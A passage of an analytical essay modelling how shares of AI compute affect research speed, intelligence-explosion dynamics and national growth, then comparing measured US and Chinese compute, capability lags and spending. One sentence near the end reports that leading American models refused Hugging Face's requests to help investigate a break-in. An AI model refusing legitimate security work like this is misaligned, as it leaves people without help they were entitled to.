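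By this calculation, the American advantage is smaller if China pools its compute and American companies don't. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a future in which a national Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project has 15% to 20%. By the square-root rule, the American project would do research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one, even though the essay estimates that the United States as a whole has five times China's compute.

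### Research that accelerates on a fixed stock of chips

The calculations so far hold the quality of the AI researchers fixed. If those researchers improve the software they run on, the same chips can support more or better researchers, who improve the software further. The runaway version of this process is called a software intelligence explosion.

Whether it runs away depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it, and finds that software has probably grown faster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes this comparison as a single number:

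*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If *r* is 2, each further doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The second doubling then takes about 4.2 months and the third takes 3 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last, with only twice as many researchers, so the second takes a year and the third takes two years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months.

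The same model shows what happens to a minority share of compute. Let *S* be software efficiency and *C* a fixed stock of compute, so that the number of AI researchers is proportional to S × C. A standard way to write their progress is

growth rate of *S* = (S × C)^*λ* / S^*β*

Here λ measures the returns to parallel research (0.5 under the square-root rule), β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. If *r* is below 1, growth slows, and in the long run *S* becomes proportional to C^(r/(1 − r)) times a function of time that is the same for both sides. The ratio between the two sides' software therefore approaches their compute ratio raised to the power r/(1 − r).

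| *r* | Limit of the leader's software advantage, with nine times the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 729 to 1 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The leader also has nine times as many chips to run its better software on, so at *r* = 0.5 its AI workforce would eventually do 81 times as much work as the follower's. A minority share of compute can therefore yield a much smaller share of AI work, even without explosive growth in research progress.

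If *r* is above 1, *S* in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time proportional to 1/C^λ. No real process does this, but the model is still useful for comparing timing. If λ is 0.5 and the follower has a ninth of the leader's compute, the follower takes three times as long to make the same improvements. If the leader needed one year, the follower would need three, and for two years the leader would have a technology that the follower could hardly compete with.

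The table and these times assume that neither side learns from the other, which is false today, and that *r* stays the same as software improves. The value of *r* is uncertain around the point where it matters most, and Davidson describes one reason estimates of it may be too high. Some methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Past estimates of software progress attribute gains to such methods that partly came from larger runs, but the runs wouldn't get larger in an explosion on fixed compute.

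Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so its methods seem to have become about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should consider how well the 2026 methods would perform with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that performance, the 2026 methods are 2.5 times as efficient at fixed compute.

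He concludes that the effect is small and probably doesn't slow an explosion much. But with these numbers, the growth rate of software efficiency falls by about a quarter, so an estimated *r* of 1.2 would become 0.9. That correction matters little for predicting next year's models, but it could determine whether the leader's advantage has a limit.

Trammell adds that even a high *r* does not guarantee an explosion. The usual models assume that a developer can always speed up research by adding researchers, but he argues that only so many can work together usefully at any moment, and that raising this limit also takes research. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it only just keeps up with ordinary growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. A leader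 with nine times the chips might then be unable to use most of its extra researchers, and its advantage would shrink.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. According to Forethought's paper, this need and the months it can take to train each new generation of models are the two main obstacles to an explosion on fixed compute, and both would slow progress.

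*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models the problem with a formula that economists use when two inputs can partly replace each other:

Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is the amount of research done by AI, and α is the weight on compute. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, *Y* cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) × *K*, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. For example, if ρ is −0.2 and both inputs have equal weight, progress can become at most 32 times as fast.

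The ceiling is proportional to *K*, so two holders with more AI researchers than they can use would do research at speeds proportional to their compute. This is an elasticity of 1, instead of Parrack's 0.5. A shortage of compute for experiments slows both holders but makes the difference between their shares matter more. Experiments also have diminishing returns, since two teams can run the same experiment, so the true elasticity probably lies between 0.5 and 1.

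AI Futures Project researchers estimated how much a fixed supply of compute limits AI progress. In their model, AI systems that are each as productive as the best human researchers multiply the pool of research talent by 1,000 while compute stays the same, and progress becomes only 25 times as fast. This corresponds to an average elasticity of progress with respect to talent of about 0.47, since 1,000^0.47 is about 25.

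The essay uses this result to dismiss the idea that China could offset its lack of chips with two to four times as many talented people. At a constant elasticity of 0.47, however, that advantage would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The upper end of this range matches the speedup Parrack expects the leading American laboratory to get from its extra chips. Human talent could therefore offset a good part of a compute disadvantage today, although it would add little once millions of AI researchers were working.

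*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a stricter bottleneck, in which compute is the main limit on better methods. Adding researchers, human or AI, then makes no difference, and progress in methods follows the growth of compute. The paper acknowledges that it assumes, rather than finds, that research cannot accelerate on fixed compute. Under the same assumption, a freeze on compute would slow both sides' research.

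Records of past discoveries are a better guide to how much compute research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow this kind of innovation much.

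This favours a small holder as long as its compute grows. If the compute requirement doubles every year and a developer's research compute grows faster than that, the developer has enough compute for more of these innovations each year, whatever its share of the total. If an agreement freezes compute, the rising requirement exceeds the smaller holder's stock first. If the larger holder has nine times as much compute and the requirement doubles every year, it would exceed the larger holder's stock about three years later.

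DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer with few chips can do with good methods. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on more powerful chips. But as Epoch AI points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best in large runs, so a rival with more compute that adopts them gains at least as much. More generally, Epoch AI notes in its study of compute-poor developers that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if a new method helps both sides equally.

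Better data may be easier for a small holder to use. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer could match 2019 results with about 1/44 of the compute. The runs were small and used fairly easy tests, so the split between data and methods may differ at the frontier. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can make large gains from public materials without more chips.

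A proposal to slow AI development allows another rough check on the elasticity. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on such research. Under the square-root rule, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve research speed, which would cause a delay of about a year if the explosion was otherwise about a year away. The rule is therefore compatible with their estimate, but both come from models, and neither confirms the other.

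### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) uses this assessment to examine the feedback loop in three steps. More capable AI does more research work, this work increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Compute can be the bottleneck in the second step, because extra researchers may have to wait for chips.

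Progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, and METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the change. Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow any faster, so this counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months but was not confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific bottlenecks from the public version.

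Davidson now thinks the link from capable AI to research labour is much stronger than he used to, and the other two links slightly or somewhat stronger. He still says an explosion may or may not happen. Factors other than AI probably also helped Anthropic in late 2025, and if so, the company's record is weaker evidence of what AI researchers can do.

Other evidence is mixed. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) compared Anthropic's own tests, which showed faster progress since its Mythos models, with Epoch AI's independent tests, which did not yet show any recent acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made a one-off advance in reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, and adds that a second general acceleration should have made the frontier move four times as fast as before 2024. Each company has sped up only once, by a factor of about two. If growth speeds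 up once and then stays at the higher rate, shares remain fixed after the change.

OpenAI's pretraining record suggests a much sharper acceleration. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and that a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) reports 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed 13 models in the record and place the start of the sevenfold acceleration in February 2026.

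Steady growth in compute should have slowed the fall in loss, because under the scaling law each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. With unchanged methods, loss would fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of training compute grew at least seven times as fast. A developer whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year would have to start increasing it more than 16,000-fold a year. Scale alone could explain the break only if OpenAI had hardly increased the scale of its pretraining beforehand.

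gw thinks that this is roughly what happened, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and so had unused compute as well as its backlog of research. The model that came out around the time of the break, in March 2026, combined two years of research, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On this account, better methods contributed a great deal, but people had discovered many of them earlier, so the break is weak evidence that AI is accelerating its own improvement.

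The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set was small and that the company changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early part of the curve may be wrong, but the change came too early to explain the fall in 2026. Two general measures of AI capability don't show the same break. In a December note reported by the Swedish site Techkoll (2026), METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

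OpenAI's recent gains almost certainly came from better methods as well as scale, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. A holder of a small share of compute would benefit most if most of the gains came from methods, because methods can leak, unlike larger training runs. Pachocki admits that even publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

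### Chips that make more chips

A larger stock of compute could also grow faster by producing more compute. The Epoch AI article in which Erdil and Besiroglu derived increasing returns ends with a model of an economy where AI systems make computer chips. The economy uses a fraction *q* of its chips for training and the rest for inference, and everything it produces is more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

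dT/dt = q × K

*K* is the stock of chips, *T* is the training compute accumulated so far, and *c* is the trade-off between training and inference. The first equation gives the number of new chips, which depends on how many chips run AI systems and how well trained those systems are. The second adds each moment's training to the total. Accumulated training grows as the chip stock grows, and each doubling of accumulated training multiplies the growth rate of the chip stock by 2^c, so growth is superexponential.

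With *c* = 1, *q* = 1/2 and both *K* and *T* starting at 1, the equations have an exact solution: T = tan(π/4 + t/4) and K = (T² + 1)/2. The stock of chips grows without bound as t approaches π, or about 3.1 units of time. A follower starts with a model as well trained as the leader's but only a ninth as many chips, and gets no help from the leader afterwards.

| Time | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Follower's share |
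|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 399 | 0.63 | 0.2% |

For the first third of this period, the split barely moves and could easily look stable. By the end, the follower has over five times as many chips as it started with but almost none of the total. A rule that fixed each side's share would have to stop the leader from reinvesting, and the pressure to break the rule would be greatest when growth was fastest.

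Erdil and Besiroglu call this a toy model with many unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that chips never wear out, that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, and that nothing else limits production. Real chipmaking needs factories, electricity and lithography machines that take years to build, so a holder with a ninth of the chips but a large industrial base might build new ones faster than the leader. The model shows that increasing returns can make shares diverge, but it gives no reason to expect any particular speed.

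### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Davidson thinks AI could make growth speed up continually because a country could invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would then produce more output. A country can build these machines as fast as its economy allows, whereas population growth limits how fast it can add human workers.

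He represents superexponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, and *k* is a constant unrelated to the elasticity. The economy's growth rate is *k* times its output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. This is the case φ = 1 in the formula above.

Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of total output, and choose units so that *k* times that total is 1. At t = 1.5, the larger country's output is 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6, and the smaller country's is 0.4/(1 − 0.6), or 1. The larger country's share has risen from 60% to about 86%.

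| Time | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 to 40 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69 to 31 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86 to 14 |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.1 | 93 to 7 |
| 1.65 | 60 | 1.2 | 98 to 2 |

The smaller country's output grows throughout and nearly triples, but its share of the total falls. Its citizens may not mind this relative decline, though its military planners would be alarmed by it. A country that starts with 10% loses share much faster, and has only about 1.2% of the total at t = 1.

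These results depend on both countries having the same *k*. The smaller country in the table would keep its 40% if it turned output into growth 1.5 times as efficiently as the larger one, because the two growth rates would then be equal. A country starting with 10% would need to be nine times as efficient. Better policy or a stronger industrial base might make a country 1.5 times as efficient, but could hardly make it nine times as efficient.

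Growth would also have to become very fast for one country to reach over 99% of world output this way. Davidson estimates output would eventually have to double every couple of years. He thinks advanced technology might allow output to double in weeks, but notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

### Trade, interdependence and diffusion

Davidson's first objection to the argument is that countries trade. When two countries trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined economy, so larger trading blocs outgrow smaller ones. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the countries with the other 75% could trade among themselves and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

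Having most of the world's compute does not meet this condition, because most output today comes from people, factories and land. The United States would first have to use its lead in AI to raise its share of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

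A majority bloc would still lose a great deal by cutting itself off. No country makes everything that growth requires, and Davidson points out that the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. He supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The shares would stay the same, and the leader would regain its old output in about 19 months if output then doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade.

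This reply is weakest in assuming that everyone loses equally. If a break in trade cut the larger country's output in the 60 to 40 example by two thirds and left the smaller country's unchanged, the split would become 20 to 40, and the smaller country would start to outgrow the other. An actor that has few chips but controls something essential, such as lithography machines or a scarce material, could therefore protect itself better than its share of compute suggests.

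Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy the discoveries that leaders have to make, which is partly why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. A leading country might try to stop others from copying it, but it would have to keep out spies and hackers and prevent foreigners from taking apart even one exported robot. Its companies would also want to sell abroad, and AI developers already learn from one another's models and publications.

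He describes how this might work even if the United States had a large lead in AI. American companies would have plenty of AI labour but would need workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. They would compete to sell their services to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, where AI systems would teach workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots there. If several American companies competed, the Germans might also keep most of the profit.

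If every new method diffused instantly, each country's growth rate would depend on world output instead of its own output. Both countries would then grow at the same rate, so a 60 to 40 split would not change even though growth was superexponential. If growth instead depends half on a country's own output and half on world output, the split still widens, but much more slowly. When world output has grown sevenfold, the split is 68 to 32, compared with 86 to 14 without diffusion.

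Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He isn't sure any country would do this, because a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and a democracy would have to impoverish friendly countries as well as rivals. He thinks the most likely case is an alliance of democracies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might hesitate to join in, since a majority of them could later do the same to the rest.

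A leader might also use a temporary advantage to seize resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system could dominate economically even if everyone had the same technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources in space or only about 60%. If it could take only 60%, expanding into space would leave its share unchanged.

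## Measured compute shares and capability gaps in the United States and China

In theoretical models, the holder of a minority share of compute can end up a few months behind or with almost nothing, depending on the assumptions. The best available test is to compare the United States and China. Developers in both countries train leading models, and the American developers have had several times as much compute for years. If a minority share were worth very little, Chinese models should be far behind by now.

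### How much compute each country has

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (mounting the finished silicon together with its memory), so customs records can show where most chips go next. Epoch AI combined such records with estimates of China's own production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

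The American share is rising. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports from the same research that the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. It puts China's share at 18% by number of chips but only 10% by performance, so the average chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. China's compute is about 14% of the American total, already above the 10% ceiling that Moolenaar proposed.

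These shares are measured by where the chips are located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate count by owner, in which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American companies therefore probably own a larger share of the world's AI compute than is located in the United States.

An older method gives a smaller American advantage. In May 2025, Epoch AI added up the large clusters of AI chips it knew of and found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese data cover only verified systems and so give a lower bound. Recent national estimates are higher. Parrack puts the ratio at 9 to 1, and the Institute for Progress put it at about 8 to 1 in December 2026. American companies have probably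 pulled further ahead since 2025, but the methods differ too much to measure the change.

Smuggling is a large source of uncertainty about China's share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the rest of that total is accurate, China had between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 8% to 15% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide.

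Trade records also suggest that smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, so 1.5 gigawatts might correspond to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is twice Epoch AI's middle estimate, though it may include another year of smuggling.

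Some Chinese figures are much more favourable to China. One Chinese academician gives it 21% of the world's compute and the United States 46%. The difference probably does not come from a higher count of China's chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, announced at a Chinese industry conference, and a forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year. An EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations a second, here on 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about 10^15, so the forecast equals about a million H100s, half of Epoch AI's total for China.

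A million H100s would be 21% of the world's compute only if the total were about 5 million, a quarter of Epoch AI's count. If the academician started from Chinese totals like these, the figure for the rest of the world must leave out most of the chips in large American companies.

China can't keep its share of AI compute at 10% with chips from its own factories alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

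If the world's stock of compute tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, and China added only Huawei's output, China's share would fall from 10% to about 5% in one year. This assumes that Nvidia would supply two thirds of the new chips. Other Chinese chipmakers would raise China's share slightly, but China has needed foreign chips, legal or smuggled, to keep its share from falling much faster.

### How far behind Chinese models are

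The size of the capability gap depends heavily on the measure. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model scored over 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model scored under 1,000. A 300-point lead on Arena's scale means voters prefer the leader's answer about 85% of the time. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that China had nearly closed this gap by March 2026.

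Votes are a weak test of the best models, because both models can answer many everyday questions well. In testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that American models still clearly led on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and long tasks. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Cain (2026) reports in *China has subverted the AI race* that the model entered a leading capability index in third place, behind two American systems.

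Most experts express the capability gap as a time lag. Jake Sullivan, a former US National Security Adviser, said in October 2026 that the American lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and estimated that the United States had about seven times as much compute as China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a forecast of up to nine months.

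The gap in revenue is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But The Next Web (2026), also drawing on the Stanford index, reports that China installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots in a year as the United States.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% |
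| Arena votes, March 2026 | Slightly ahead | Nearly level |
| Lag of the best models, late 2026 | Leads | 6 to 9 months behind |
| AI revenue (leading companies) | 10 | 1 |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | 34,200 | 295,000 |

The models of diminishing returns predict a small gap in quality and a large gap in quantity. Revenue is the closest measure of total output in the table, and its ratio of 10 to 1 is not far from the compute ratio of 7.2 to 1. This implies an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute of about 1.2. If output grew with the square of compute, as Erdil and Besiroglu's model implies at *c* = 1, the ratio would be about 52 to 1.

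This comparison is too rough to refute that model. It leaves out Google and every other American developer, and falling prices can make a large gap in output look small when measured by revenue. The 52-to-1 figure is also calculated as if each side trained entirely on its own, but Chinese developers learn from American models.

### The lag that the shares predict

For a compute ratio of 7.2 to 1, the lag formula from the section on diminishing returns predicts a lag of about nine and a half months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and about 17 months if it grows fourfold. The observed lag of six to nine months is a little shorter than the first prediction and much shorter than the second.

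The formula can also be used to calculate a compute ratio from a lag. At twelvefold growth, a lag of six months corresponds to a ratio of 3.5 to 1, and a lag of nine months to 6.4 to 1. Parrack also estimates a ratio of 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart, but this match gives the formula only limited support because other estimates of the ratio between laboratories are much higher. In December 2026 the Institute for Progress put it at about 10 to 1 for the two countries' top five laboratories, which would mean a lag of 11 months.

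So the leading Chinese laboratories either have more compute than most estimates suggest or get more out of it than the formula predicts, and there is evidence for both.

### Help that does not appear in China's share

Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and the customs figures don't count those chips as Chinese. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes them because it covers only chips that physically entered China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to this practice, and that in August an American agency was trying to find out how much of it there was.

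If rented chips added 50% to China's own compute, the ratio would fall from 7.2:1 to 4.8:1. The predicted lag at twelvefold growth would then be under eight months, within the observed range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a method that could check this assumption, using two estimates. One counts every chip that China has obtained. The other infers from the models how much compute Chinese developers used to train and run them, wherever the chips were.

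Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before the 2023 rules. These chips are better suited to large training runs than Huawei's, so they have been more useful to developers like DeepSeek than their share of the total suggests. They become less useful each year as the largest training runs grow.

Distillation makes the capability gap an even poorer measure of how much compute matters, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from American training compute without holding any of it. Published methods do the same to a lesser degree. Without this help, the gap might be much wider, and a small share of compute would look much less useful.

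In November 2026, the American government began requiring licences for large-scale remote use of compute, and American developers acted against distillation at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. According to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times that month, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign compute entirely.

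Longer gaps between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A developer's best model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moving from six-month to yearly releases would therefore add three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a new release.

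Moonshot's expectation also suggests how much it depends on foreign chips. A developer would have to lose three quarters of its compute to fall to half speed if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, or half of it if speed is proportional to compute. But the forecast is Moonshot's own, reported second-hand, and a company that wants access to foreign chips has a reason to make the loss sound serious.

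### Money, talent and data

The two countries differ in capital as well as compute, so compute can't explain the whole gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or about 2% of American GDP. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Even if export controls ended, Chinese companies could not afford as many chips as American ones. Chan says that Chinese startups, too, are short of capital as well as chips.

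The Stanford index puts American private investment in AI at 23 times China's. The Next Web notes that the true ratio is probably smaller, because the Chinese government also invests through state funds that don't appear in data on private capital.

Much of this money buys compute, however, so it is partly the same advantage counted twice. Only the money spent on other things, such as salaries and data, is a separate reason for the American lead. The American advantage in talent also depends partly on compute. Wang writes that American laboratories attract many researchers from China because they have more revenue to pay higher salaries, but also because they give researchers much more compute to work with. Some of the advantage in talent would disappear if American laboratories lost their advantage in chips.

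Either country may have the advantage in data. A developer with ten times the revenue sees more of what paying customers ask for, and can use it to train better models. China has more factories full of robots from which to collect data on physical work. The Next Web reports that China also has about twice the spare generating capacity it needs, while underinvestment in the American grid may limit new data centres. No one knows how much compute any of these differences is worth, so it is impossible to say what lag would remain if the two countries had equal numbers of chips.

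### A nation's share and its largest project's share

Companies rather than nations train AI models, and the two countries divide their compute among companies in different ways. The AI Futures Project argues that strength in AI depends on how much compute a single project has. It estimated in an essay that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute (not all of it used for AI), OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

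Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier. OpenAI was therefore using almost as much AI compute as there was in all of China.

Even so, most American compute did not go to frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Google and Meta use much of their compute to recommend videos and posts and to choose advertisements, and Google also rents a lot of its compute to other companies. Open models and smaller developers use some of the rest.

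China could gain more than the United States by pooling its compute. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese government begins to concentrate compute in 2026 and gets two thirds of the national total into one project. Two thirds of China's 2 million H100-equivalents is about 1.3 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be only 1.3 times as much, so at twelvefold annual growth the Chinese project would lag by about five weeks.

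That calculation is generous to China because the country's compute is spread across distant data centres, includes Nvidia and Huawei chips that need different software, and is largely being used by companies to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. In late 2026, the leading Chinese developers were still separate companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American lead in compute is 10 to 1 between top laboratories and 8 to 1 between the countries, which suggests that China's top laboratories use a smaller share of their country's compute than America's do.

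The United States could also concentrate its compute. According to Epoch AI's rough figures, the five leading American laboratories together had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than four times as much as the pooled Chinese project would have. Some concentration is happening without a government plan. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 15% of China's total compute a few months earlier.

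OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then depend on how fast the whole industry could make chips. Long before that, the ratio between two countries' total compute would be a much better guide to the ratio between their largest projects.

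### Two readings of the record

In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing AI. It considers American export controls a great success, even though Chinese models have come close to American ones. It attributes the small gap to outside help and expects the gap to widen if the United States cuts off that help. Anthropic thinks there is only limited time to act before AI can change the balance of power among nations. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policy it recommends, but reported warnings from Chinese companies also support its view.

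Others think that comparing frontier models misses what China is trying to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* accepts that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and a race to AGI mattered. But it argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into the rest of the economy, and it attributes this focus to government policy and the limits on Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

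If China chose adoption because it lacks chips, its strategy is itself an effect of its small share of compute. Feith reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about limited access to compute, which supports this explanation.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. These chips would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by almost a third. A government that thought compute would soon be decisive would be unlikely to keep them out, unless it thought dependence on American chips was the greater danger.

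China can also gain influence from its open models without supplying the compute to run them. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services now help Chinese models spread. China's 10% share of compute therefore doesn't limit how widely people use its models.

This kind of influence is hard to turn into strategic power, because a developer can't take back a model that someone has downloaded. The United States can withdraw access to a model that runs only in its companies' data centres. According to Cain, it did so with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when an export-control order suspended access until 1 July. The risk of such an order also gives customers a reason to prefer open models. Cain also writes that the American company Hugging Face used a Chinese open model from Z.ai to investigate a break-in after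 leading American models refused its requests.

The two readings differ mainly over which of the three steps from compute to power matters most. If most power comes from having the best model or running the most AI workers, the American advantage in compute should eventually be decisive. If it comes from how fast factories, hospitals and armed forces adopt models that are good enough, a six-month delay is a minor handicap. So far there is little evidence of strategic power in either case, because benchmark scores and robot installations do not measure either country's ability to get its way against the other.

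### States with a few percent or less

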